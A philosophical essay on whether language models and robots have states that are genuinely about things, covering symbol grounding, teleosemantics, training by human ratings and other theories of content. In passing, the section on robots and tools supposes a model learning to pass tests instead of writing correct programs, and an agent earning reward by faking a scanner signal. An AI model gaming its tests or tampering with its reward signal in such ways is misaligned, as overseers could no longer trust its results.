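A network that only completes sentences deals with the word "door", not with doors as a robot's network does. Many philosophers and linguists have concluded that its states can't be about doors, however neatly they are arranged. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) traces this argument to John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. Slips of paper covered in Chinese characters come through a slot, and the person pushes out other slips by following rules based only on the characters' shapes. The replies are so good that Chinese speakers outside believe a fluent speaker is writing them, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their shapes, which is all a computer program does, is not enough for understanding.

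In 1990 Stevan Harnad turned this into the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them by interpreting them. For example, someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would go from one string of characters to another forever. A system's symbols might be about things without the system understanding them, since the delivery robot's sensor could represent a closed door without understanding anything.

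Language models process learned vectors rather than programmer-defined symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that vectors face the same difficulty, since relating numbers only to other numbers seems to bring a system no closer to the world than relating symbols only to other symbols.

### The octopus and the coconut

The best-known version of the argument about language models comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who published it in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. When the castaway mentions coconuts, the octopus has no way of connecting the signal with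 the fruit.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked something unusual, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's version assumes that the castaways might never notice the switch. The argument then doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs:

1. A network trained only on text has contact with words but not with the things the words are about.
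2. A state can be about a thing only if it gets that content through causal or informational contact with the thing.
3. So none of the network's states is about anything except text.

Williams points out that the octopus story is most persuasive to people who already accept premise 2, the contact premise. This premise is also ambiguous about whether the contact must be direct. If it must, the premise is false of people, because most people have never been near enriched uranium, as Coelho Mollo and Millière remark, but can still think about it. If indirect contact is enough, the octopus has it, because a castaway saw a coconut and typed the word, which affected the octopus.

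A defender of the argument can reply that the indirect contact is too weak. Williams notes that people constantly write about absent, future and imaginary things, so a word is often a poor sign that the thing is there. If the hungry castaways mention coconuts just as often on days when there are none, the word carries no information about whether there is a coconut on the beach. But the messages as a whole depend on what coconuts are like, since nobody would write about drinking from them if they contained no liquid. Text can therefore carry information about general facts even when it carries none about what is present. The octopus's states still carry at least as much information about the signals as about coconuts, so anyone who thinks the states are about coconuts has to explain why their content is the more distant thing.

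### Structure that survives in the text

Anders Søgaard rejects the contact premise. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), he holds that language models represent meanings because the arrangement of their vectors is nearly isomorphic to arrangements in other languages, in perception and in physical space. On this view, the octopus needs no contact with coconuts as long as the messages preserve enough of the pattern that coconuts belong to.

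Coelho Mollo and Millière give some reasons to expect text to preserve such patterns. Events in stories usually appear in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for closely related things tend to be close together in a sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and gave language models a few examples of direction words applied to them. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could then apply the words to new grids, including rotated ones.

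The rotated grids also show a weakness of relying on structure. Rotating a grid leaves the relations among north, south, east and west unchanged, so GPT-3 could learn which way was north only from the examples. Ordinary text is irregular enough to remove most such symmetries, but not all the ambiguity. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same, a network would plausibly learn the same weights from them.

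This is less damaging than it looks, because the statistics would rarely be the same. If "coconut" meant thunder and the other words kept their meanings, nobody would write about climbing a tree to fetch one. The example needs another subject matter with the same structure. Suppose a different species of tree on a distant planet bore fruit that looked, tasted and cracked just like coconuts. The octopus's states would match that fruit as well as they match coconuts, just as the robot's plan of the third floor fits the identical fourth floor. Only the cable connects the octopus with the local fruit. So structure might determine what kind of thing a state is about, but when two things match it perfectly, a causal link is still needed to determine which one it is about.

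Logical words should be the easiest case for a structural theory, because they have no object to be in contact with. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Someone who means *and* by "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer both A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND gate, an electronic component, follows the same pattern with high voltages in place of true sentences, but does not thereby express the thought that two things are both true. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B already have contents that can be true or false.

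Søgaard's argument also requires the network to exploit its match with the world, not just a match with word statistics. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as success for the network, and we can't explain that without considering how it was trained.

### What the training rewarded

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their answer on teleosemantics. They call the connection between a representation and a thing in the world referential grounding, and distinguish it from four other things that people call grounding: connections between words, connections between words and sensory images, agreement between speakers about what they mean, and links to a store of facts. Only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the others either connect representations only to each other or presuppose that some representations already have content. On their theory, a network's state is referentially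 grounded if it carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain, and has the function of doing so because training selected it for carrying that information.

The basic training of a language model poses a difficulty because it seems to select only for good predictions of text. Williams therefore distinguishes between stages of training. In the first, the network learns to predict the next token, and predicting a false sentence counts as a success if the text contained it. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same prompt, often with instructions to prefer honest and helpful ones. Another network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and developers adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. At this stage, an answer can score lower because it is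 false.

Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. At first the news hardly spreads, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody has retrained the language model, and it gives the same answer.

| How the model was trained | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" just after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Only to predict text | Success | Success |
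| Also on ratings of truthfulness | Success | Failure |

The failure gives Coelho Mollo and Millière the standard they need, one that depends on facts about Poland and not just on what people write. The model doesn't have to meet this standard every time, since a state whose function is to track the facts can still misrepresent them.

The theory has a strange consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that has learned only to predict text but, by extraordinary luck, ends up with exactly the same weights as one that has also learned from ratings. Its states have only the functions that prediction gave them. In Williams's example, both networks would answer "Warsaw" after the move, but only one would have made a mistake. Anyone who accepted the historical verdict on the three delivery robots with identical weights should accept this too.

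Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough for a system to mean things in the world. Because each situation can be described in many ways, a network can save capacity by inferring the situation and predicting the words from it, instead of memorising sentences. Their main example is the Othello network, whose record of the board helps it predict moves.

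This argument is hard to extend to ordinary text, as the example of Poland's new capital shows. Just after the move, a network that tracked what writers believed would predict their sentences better than one that tracked the actual capital. Learning to predict text therefore favours states that track the facts only to the extent that writers do. In Othello, the transcripts always match the board, so this difference doesn't arise. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument to apply only in limited domains.

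Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that even human feedback connects a network to the world only through the people who give it. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model that gives a false answer gets a low score from someone who thinks it is false. If the raters haven't heard about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw" and penalise the right answer. This suggests that the model is really being trained to win approval, much as the child who learned when to clap was learning to get smiles.

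The objection is strong when raters go by their impressions but weaker when they check the answers. If a rater looks up the capital of Poland before scoring an answer, the fact about Poland helps explain the score, and states that carry information about Poland will do better than those that carry information only about the rater's tastes. So the case for functions that involve the world varies by subject, even within a single model.

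A borrowed connection may not be a defect, either. The raters have to interpret the model's answers, so their interpretations help cause the states it ends up with. But after training, those states keep their functions whether or not anyone reads the output, and nobody ever assigned them a content, so their content could still be underived. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly separate the question of how a network's states came to have content from the question of whether they have it. Human feedback could not explain how content first arose, since the raters' thoughts already have it, but a theory of language models doesn't have to explain that.

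### Words that keep their reference

Another way to answer the octopus argument is to look at the history of the words. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers, each of whom picked up the name from another, leads back to the occasion when the person was named. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024, arguing that the models' inputs are words with a history of meaningful use, not bare shapes.

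Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell an example in which Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She refers to him even though her only belief about him is wrong. If reading the website is enough for Lucy to refer to Peano, reading text might be enough for a network to do the same.

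Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever made a related proposal in 2021. Suppose a system has gathered information under a name, like a file. On their view, the system can use the name to denote whatever was the main source of that information in training, even if much of the information is false. The system needs no beliefs or intentions to do this.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that reference requires an intention. "A bat is stuck in the window" might be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker has in mind. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says this. Everyone else can see the cricket bat and takes her to mean that, but what she said still seems false because she meant the animal. Kripke himself thought that borrowing a name required an intention to use it as the previous speaker did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name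 to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.

They argue that a language model can't have even an unconscious intention of this kind, partly because it has the same vector for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the vector the network starts with. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, so in later layers "bat" can have a different vector after a description of a cave than after a description of a cricket match. They also point out that the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and conclude that it has no way of knowing that its vectors encode language. But a cell in the visual cortex can't independently check that its signals come from an eye, and in both cases what matters is what the system has learned to do with the signals.

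On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, a speaker's unconscious intention consists in a certain thought explaining the speaker's words. A network may well have a state that differs between the two sorts of bat and explains which words it produces. The disagreement is then over whether that state is about bats, and appealing to a chain of speakers may not settle this.

Words can keep their reference when they pass through a device that has no states about the things they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is as meaningful as the original, but nothing inside the photocopier is about pesticides. Similarly, the octopus's message might refer to coconuts even if the octopus's internal states are only about signals. Mandelkern and Linzen would then be right about the message, and Bender and Koller would be right about the octopus.

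Rhee similarly objects that inheritance explains how a model's words are connected with earlier uses, but not what internal organisation allows the model to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas and keep talking about the right one. Rhee thinks training turns the relations that human practice has left in language into numerical relations inside the network, which may give the model a derivative form of reference.

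Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and treat the model as another link in the chain of testimony, with internal states that are about uranium in the same way that most people's thoughts are. A path from the state to the thing is not enough for this. The pointer that language models use in stories about drinks leads to the word "coffee", and the history of the word leads to coffee. But a library shelf mark that leads to a book about Napoleon picks out the book, not Napoleon. For the network's state to be about coffee, the network's success must depend in some way on coffee, so an account based on inheritance must also appeal to function.

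### Cameras, tools and robots

The octopus is a poor model of the leading systems of 2026, which take in images as well as text, search the web and run programs. Some also control robots. Developers also train these systems on results that a program can check. These additions relate the systems to the world in different ways, and not all of them affect what the systems' states are about.

The most obvious way to give a system trained on text contact with the world is to add a camera. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, holds that people learn the meaning of "red" through experience with red things, and Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting a word with an image inside the system doesn't explain what makes the image about anything.

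They illustrate the point with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records people's sensory and motor signals in daily life. A network that learned to continue these recordings would have far more information about the world than a language model has. But it would still be learning from records of other people's interactions with the world, and rich sensory data would not by itself give its states the function of representing things. For the same reason, they consider CLIP, a network trained on images and text, a poor candidate for referential grounding.

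Unlike text, a camera's image changes when someone moves a cup, so the system can use the image to track that particular cup and pick it out. But the camera doesn't settle whether the system's states are about the cup or about a pattern of pixels. This is the distance problem again, and better cameras don't solve it.

Tools give a model access to present facts. If Poland's capital moved to Kraków, a model with a search engine could find this out and answer correctly without retraining. The search returns more text, so it adds a link to the chain of testimony. A request to a thermometer returns a measurement, which is a case of tracking. Neither call by itself changes what the network's states are for. If training has never rewarded the network for using the thermometer's reading correctly, the number may be just another token to continue from.

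In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. The language model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot body adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, Coelho Mollo and Millière judge newer robots differently. They discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from combinations of images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. Training keeps at least some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about the right result. These states therefore track the environment and have a function that depends on physical success.

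How far a robot's standard of success involves the world depends on its training. If the robot learns only by imitating recorded movements, its immediate standard of success is matching the recording, much as a language model's is predicting the next token. If someone drops a cup in a recording, pure imitation rewards the robot for dropping it too, whereas training on the outcome would penalise the drop. By Williams's reasoning, only outcome training makes what happens to the cup part of the robot's standard of success.

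A model can also be trained on checked outcomes without a robot. If it writes a program and a computer runs the program on test cases, the score depends on what the program does rather than on what a rater believes. This avoids Cojocariu's objection about raters, although people still choose the tests. But the functions this training gives the model's states concern programs rather than coconuts. A program can also pass every test and still be wrong, so one can ask whether the model's task is to write correct programs or to pass tests, just as one can ask whether the frog's task is to catch flies or small dark things.

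A parcel-handling agent could have a standard tied more closely to the world if its reward came from a scanner at the recipient's door. States that tracked the parcels' locations would then persist because parcels arrived. If the agent could get the same reward by sending the scanner's signal itself, training might instead favour states that tracked the signal.

Even when training involves the world, the resulting contents may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. For example, the state behind the answer "Warsaw" might represent something like *the city people accept as Poland's capital*, and so would still be correct just after the capital moved.

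They also ask which part of a modern system has the content: the language model, a planning component, or the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools. Suppose Poland's capital has moved from Warsaw to Kraków. The language model's stored state still favours "Warsaw", but a search returns a page about the move, and the system answers "Kraków". The system as a whole got the answer right, but if the stored state has the function of tracking the real capital, that state was wrong and the search made up for it. Attributing an error to the language model explains why the answer goes back to "Warsaw" when the search engine is unavailable, which we would miss by looking only at the whole system.

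## Views on which neither relation is enough for meaning

On most theories of content, tracking and correspondence yield content when combined with a function or a use. Some philosophers think this gives states the wrong contents, or no content at all. We can compare their views using a delivery robot that works perfectly. Its sensor never mistakes a wardrobe for a door, its floor plan has exactly the right links, and its program uses both to deliver every parcel.

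### Consciousness as the source of content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness grounded in phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, some aboutness is grounded this way, and all other aboutness derives at least partly from it. Angela Mendelovici, Uriah Kriegel and Terence Horgan have defended versions of the theory. One reason to ground aboutness in consciousness is that what a state represents may differ systematically from what it tracks.

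Colour may be an example. A ripe tomato has a reflectance, which is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength, and this reliably causes people to have experiences of red. Since the seventeenth century, many have held that nothing in the tomato resembles the redness people see. If they are right, every such experience is false, because it attributes to the tomato a redness that it lacks. But the experience is false in the same way every time, so it still helps people pick ripe fruit. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, calls this reliable misrepresentation. A case is "clean" if, among other things, the state is useful, stable across generations and robustly connected to its usual cause. Mendelovici counts teleosemantics as a tracking theory, and argues against all such theories as follows:

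1. On a tracking theory, the conditions that fix a state's content are also those in which the state works as it should. The state can therefore be false only if something else has gone wrong too.
2. In a clean case of reliable misrepresentation, the state is always false but nothing else has gone wrong.
3. So tracking theories imply that there are no clean cases.
4. A theory of content should not rule out clean cases in advance.
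5. So tracking theories are mistaken.

Teleosemantics allows reliable misrepresentation for a while. Suppose a state means *P* because responding to *P* helped an animal's ancestors. Then *P* disappears from the environment and *Q* starts to trigger the state instead, so every occurrence is false. But if responding to *Q* is useful, natural selection will preserve the state because of *Q*, and in later generations it will mean *Q* and be true.

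Mendelovici's other example is the feeling of heaviness. People may experience heaviness as a property of the object itself, which would explain why they expect an object that is hard to lift on Earth to be hard to lift on the Moon too. But the feeling tracks weight, which is a relation between the object and the planet or moon it is on. A 6-kilogram parcel weighs about 59 newtons on Earth and about 10 on the Moon. Structural correspondence gives the same result as tracking here, because differences in felt heaviness mirror differences in weight.

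Marc Artiga accepts that teleosemantics rules out clean cases but sees nothing wrong with this. If a property explains why natural selection preserved a system, the property must have existed, so it is no surprise that useful experiences represent real properties. Mendelovici replies that this makes it too easy to prove that properties are real. Someone could establish that tomatoes are red, in the way people see them as red, just by checking that experiences of red are useful, when we would normally expect to have to investigate tomatoes.

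Mendelovici's reply is persuasive about colour. The heaviness example is weaker, since the feeling might represent weight correctly while people have a false belief about what weight is. More importantly, the argument assumes that we can know what a state represents before we have a theory of content. People seem to know this about their own experiences, but nobody knows it about a frog's visual state or a robot's sensor, so the argument gives much less reason to reject tracking theories of those states.

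### How colours resemble one another

Dretske and Michael Tye extended tracking to consciousness itself. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, survey the debate over the resulting theory, which equates having an experience with tracking the surroundings in a particular way. On this view, what it is like to see a tomato depends on the shape and reflectance that the visual system tracks. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, argues that the structure of experience counts against it:

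1. If the view is right, similarities among experiences must come from similarities among the properties they track.
2. Seeing blue is more like seeing purple than like seeing green. But the reflectances of blue things are, if anything, more like those of green things than those of purple things.
3. Patterns of activity in V4, a visual area of the brain, do have the right similarities. The pattern for blue is closer to the pattern for purple than to the pattern for green, and the patterns as a whole form a circle like the familiar circle of hues.
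4. So what colour experience is like depends on the brain's own processing, and not just on what the brain tracks.

Pautz reports similar findings for other senses. The chemical properties that the nose tracks are a poor guide to which smells seem alike, while neural patterns are a good one. Judgements that one sound is twice as loud as another also fail to match the physical properties of the sounds.

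If Pautz is right, states in V4 track reflectances without mirroring the similarities among them. This also affects how to interpret the colour results for language models. CIELAB is based on human perception, so a model that matches it mirrors how colours look to people, and so may not mirror the physical properties of coloured surfaces.

One reply gives up the assumption that colours are reflectances. *In Defense of the Armchair* defends naive realism, whose supporters typically hold that colours are objective properties of things and can't be reduced to other physical properties. Blue could then be more like purple than like green, however similar or different their reflectances are. The reply keeps the idea that colour experience depends on the world, but gives up Dretske and Tye's theory, which identifies colours with reflectances.

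Pautz thinks the best argument for a tracking theory concerns shape. Nobody could have exactly the experience of seeing a tomato without it seeming to them that something round was there. But the brain state behind the experience need not contain anything round, so it is puzzling why the experience is about roundness and not some other shape. A tracking theory can explain this by the fact that round things normally cause the state.

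The alternative, that the brain state is enough for the experience, has a strange consequence. Pautz imagines part of a brain that comes into existence by chance in a vat and spends five minutes in the same state as the brain of someone looking at a tomato. On this view, it would seem to the brain that something round is there, although nothing round has ever affected it. Horgan and others have used intuitions about such brains to argue against tracking theories of consciousness. Pautz (2014), in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism*, considers those intuitions too controversial and relies on psychophysics and neuroscience instead. But Pautz accepts the consequence and concludes that representing roundness in experience is not identical with any physical or functional relation to roundness, even if brain states always give rise to it.

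That is a serious drawback for a theory of aboutness, because it leaves the relation between experience and roundness unexplained. In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget acknowledge that only tracking theories are meant to explain aboutness in naturalistic terms, but they suggest that naturalistic considerations may favour phenomenal theories in the end. Woodward goes further, holding that causal relations alone can't give anything intentionality. A defender of tracking would say that Woodward's claim assumes the point at issue.

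One can also accept Pautz's evidence without basing content on consciousness. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, describes Papineau as holding that experiences are internal states that correlate with things in the world, but that what they are like doesn't by itself give them truth conditions. On such a view, the brain could determine what seeing blue is like while something else, such as biological function, determines what the experience is about.

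If the phenomenal intentionality theory is right and the perfected robot is not conscious, its states can have only the content they derive from conscious beings, such as its engineers. If the robot is conscious, its experiences might represent something quite different from the doors it tracks. The theory does not rule out the possibility of an unconscious machine with its own content, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers only actual intentional states, but it would be false if someone built such a machine.

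### Covariation and correctness

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin explain the most basic kinds of thinking without content, whether or not the thinker is conscious. They call their approach radical enactivism. On this approach, basic thinking consists in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a book they published in 2013, describes their "Hard Problem of Content" as the challenge of explaining truth, reference and accuracy in naturalistic terms. Their argument is roughly this:

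1. A state has content only if it has conditions of correctness, so that it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. The only kind of information that a naturalistic theory can take for granted is covariation.
3. Covariation has no conditions of correctness. Two things either vary together or they don't.
4. So a theory that starts from information still has to explain where content comes from.

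Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, add that information is not a substance that brains pick up, store and pass around. The robot's original sensor, for example, carried less information about doors in a building where few were closed, although nothing inside the sensor had changed. Hutto and Myin hold that neural activity guides behaviour by maintaining connections with features of the world, and that it can do so without representing them. In a comment on their post, Eric Thomson objected that physiologists routinely measure how internal states covary with the world, and that these measurements help explain what animals do.

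According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin think that a frog targets the fly without representing it under any description, so there is no need to decide whether the frog's visual state means *frog food* or *something small, dark and moving*. They call this directedness "ur-intentionality". They do accept that people who have language can have thoughts with content, which can be true or false.

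Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, agrees that covariation isn't content and says the same of structural similarity. A relation holds only if the things it relates exist, but people can think about things that don't exist. But he argues that hardly any current theorist identifies content with covariation. Dretske and Millikan add function, and a state with the function of indicating closed doors keeps that function even when a wardrobe triggers it. In Mark Bickhard's theory, a state implies that a certain action would succeed in the present circumstances, and it is false if the action would fail.

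Hutto and Myin can respond that failure is different from falsehood, since a heart that stops pumping has failed in its function without making a false claim. They accept that natural selection gives states functions, and deny only that this gives them content. But a heart fails because of what it does, whereas a sensor whose function is to switch on only when there is a closed door can fail because of what is in front of it. Describing the sensor's failure requires comparing its state with a specific condition in the world. A match between the two is at least a simple form of correctness, though someone could reasonably reserve "true" and "false" for something richer.

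Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They assume that sentences can be true or false, although nobody has a complete naturalistic account of truth for a natural language. The logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth works for formal languages, but Tarski himself denied that it worked for natural ones. If Hutto and Myin may assume that such an account is possible for sentences, other theorists may assume the same for mental states. If they gave up truth for sentences as well, they could no longer claim that their own theory was true. So they need an account of why language is special, and would probably look for one in social practices.

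On their view, the perfected robot would be well attuned to the building, and its states might be directed at particular doors if they had the right functions. But none of those states would be true or false, and making the sensor or the floor plan more accurate would not change this.

### How anything began to represent

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that philosophers have not explained how any physical system first came to have content. Wu distinguishes natural information, which is covariation, from statistical encoding, which compresses the regularities in a dataset, as a network's activations do. Neither is enough for what Wu calls content-manipulable representation, in which a state stands for something and the system's later operations depend on what it stands for. Such a state can also misrepresent, and this counts as a failure within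 the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement.

A theory of how representations first arose has to start with a system that has none. Wu argues that the leading theories start with systems that already represent. Teleosemantics, for example, starts with mechanisms whose outputs other mechanisms already use to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks a system with this organised use already represents. If the theory explains the use by appealing to some earlier representation, it then has to explain that one, and so on without end. Wu concludes that explaining the origin of representation may require different concepts, not that it is impossible.

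Wu's argument that teleosemantics presupposes content at the start seems too quick. When a harmful chemical makes a bacterium tumble, the receptor only has to start a chain of chemical reactions. If bacteria with this chain survive more often, the receptor acquires a function it didn't have at first. Shea's accidental device Catcher similarly starts with no content and acquires some when feedback reinforces catching. Neither example begins with a state that is about anything. Wu could reply that these states are too simple to count as content-manipulable, since the bacterium may have no way of registering its own mistakes. The step from simple to richer representation would then remain unexplained, but the argument would no longer show that teleosemantics presupposes content at the start.

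Wu uses language models as a test case because they perform impressively, but it isn't clear that they have made the transition to representation. If their states are sensitive to content, the models should perform well even when the content of a problem and the statistics of its wording point to different answers. Wu cites evaluations from 2023 and 2024 in which models did badly on such problems. These evaluations are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but Wu's main argument doesn't depend on them.

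The perfected robot's success would show that it had natural information and useful encodings, but Wu's account leaves open whether it represented anything. Nothing ever goes wrong for this robot, so to find out, an engineer would have to cause a mistake, for instance by moving a wall overnight, and check whether the robot's own processing detected that the old plan was wrong.

### Content as an explanatory gloss

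An engineer who describes the old plan as wrong might be stating a fact about the robot or choosing a helpful description of it. Frances Egan's deflationary view of content makes the choice of description important:

1. A computational theory explains a device's abilities by specifying the mathematical function it computes and how its physical states compute it.
2. The device would compute the same function in surroundings where its states tracked different things.
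3. So what its states are about in its usual surroundings is not an essential part of the computational theory. Theorists add it as a gloss, to show how computing the function helps the device with a task that interests them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, in effect subtracts the number of characters in a line from the line's width. A network in a delivery van could use the same subtraction to work out how many more parcels would fit. Only the gloss on the mathematics would change, from characters to parcels. The choice between Millikan's and Neander's contents for the frog's visual state may likewise depend on what the theorist wants to explain.

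In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) similarly separate three questions that people can confuse when they make claims about a neural network's meaning: which objects and properties a theorist assigns to its vectors, whether the vectors really stand for those things, and what makes them do so. Their own theory addresses only the first question. It treats each position in a vector as the value of some property and works out how the properties change as the network processes the vector.

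In a transformer, for instance, each module's output is added to its input. If a position holds 6 in the input and 2 in the output, the sum is 8. A theorist who interprets the 6 as a parcel's weight and the 2 as its urgency must, under the theory, interpret the 8 as urgency, because the sum takes the interpretation of the module's output. The numbers alone do not determine this, since adding them in either order gives 8. Giunti and Garavaglia accept that even an orderly interpretation of this kind does not show that the network represents anything. They cite Phillip Kieval's 2026 warning against inferring philosophical representationalism directly from the success of representation learning, in which networks develop their own internal codes.

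The strongest objection to treating content as a gloss is that computation alone doesn't explain success. The robot's computation explains why it searches its plan as it does, but its arrival at the store also depends on the match between links and doorways, which existed before any theorist described it. Egan could accept this and still deny that the match has a single correct description independent of anyone's explanatory interests. Wu adds that the deflationary view leaves open what makes a system eligible for a gloss at all. It is helpful to interpret the robot's plan as a map, but not the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade.

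Dennett reaches a similar position by considering how we predict behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by tracing its circuits, or by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. The second method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is far quicker and usually works. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts what it will do. The pattern in the system's behaviour is real, because anyone who ignored it would lose a good way to predict what the system will do. But if two sets of beliefs predict the behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which set the system has.

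Critics object that this view ignores how a system works inside. A robot that searches a floor plan and one that looks up the next room in a table behave identically in an unchanging building, so Dennett seems committed to attributing the same beliefs to both. He can reply that they would behave differently once the building changed, because the table would need more corrections than the plan. But a large enough table could include every such change in advance, and then the robots would differ only internally.

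Both views change what it means to ask whether a machine "really" represents. Researchers can still find out what the perfected robot computes, which structures in the building its states match, and how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior. If it does as well on these tests as a rat, it represents its surroundings in the same sense as the rat. For Dennett, people represent their surroundings in that sense too. The question of whether the robot's sensor really represents doors, and not merely flat upright surfaces, might then have no answer.

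### Meaning as use among speakers

Some philosophers think content begins with language. According to inferential role theories, a word's meaning depends on which conclusions people may draw from it and what would justify them in using it. Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may track red things as reliably as a person does, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. For Brandom, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and ask them to justify.

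Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier argued that words have meaning through their use in shared activities, which he called language games. He imagined a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. Since nothing apart from the diarist's own impression could show that an entry was mistaken, "S" has no standard of correct use. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, combines these ideas into an argument about language models:

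1. Whether an output is meaningful depends on standards for using it correctly.
2. No fact about an isolated system determines those standards.
3. They exist only in a practice whose participants assess one another's claims and can hold one another responsible for them.
4. When people use language models, only the people do this.
5. So the meaning of the exchange lies on the human side.

Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein supports the claim about isolated systems. Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a device has only been given numbers below 57, its past answers fit both operations. Its physical structure may determine what it will answer next, but not whether that answer will be right.

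Fenoglio argues that a richer model of the world would not give AI systems the understanding they lack. Many researchers hope it would, but Fenoglio thinks they are mistaken about what kind of thing meaning is, and writes that "a world model is a representation without a practice". A more detailed model gives people more to interpret but brings the system no closer to meaning. Fenoglio discusses an architecture proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which ignores details that don't matter for its predictions. The designers choose the objectives that determine which details matter, so the standard of relevance still comes from people.

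Supporters of teleosemantics can accept that an isolated system has no standards of correctness and still draw a different conclusion, because they derive those standards from a history of selection or learning. Frogs were catching flies long before there was any practice of asking for reasons. Kripke's puzzle also applies to communities, whose members have only ever added finitely many numbers. And to hold one another responsible, people must hear and remember what others have said. If all content came from the practice of asking for reasons, these abilities would have to work without content, at least at first.

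Perhaps the two sides are explaining different things. In another comment on Hutto and Myin's post, Carl Sachs pointed to Huw Price's distinction between e-representations, which track the environment, and i-representations, which get their content from their role in reasoning. The parrot has only the first kind. Woodward argues that inferential role theories have a problem too, because a state's role within a system doesn't give it a determinate content, and adding tracking to solve this brings back the mismatch between what people track and what they represent.

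Fenoglio's argument is therefore more convincing about claims than about internal states. It gives a good reason to deny that a language model makes a commitment when it answers a question, but less reason to deny that a rat's place cells represent places or that the robot's plan represents a building, since neither is a move in a conversation.

Fenoglio holds that the perfected robot would mean nothing by the message "Parcel delivered", even if the message were always true. The office staff would give the message its meaning by relying on it, checking it and deciding who was to blame if a parcel went missing. No test of the robot's abilities could show otherwise, because the robot lacks a position in this practice, not an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. To have one, the robot would have to bear the consequences of its claims,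 and the staff would have to be able to challenge those claims and withdraw its authority to make them.
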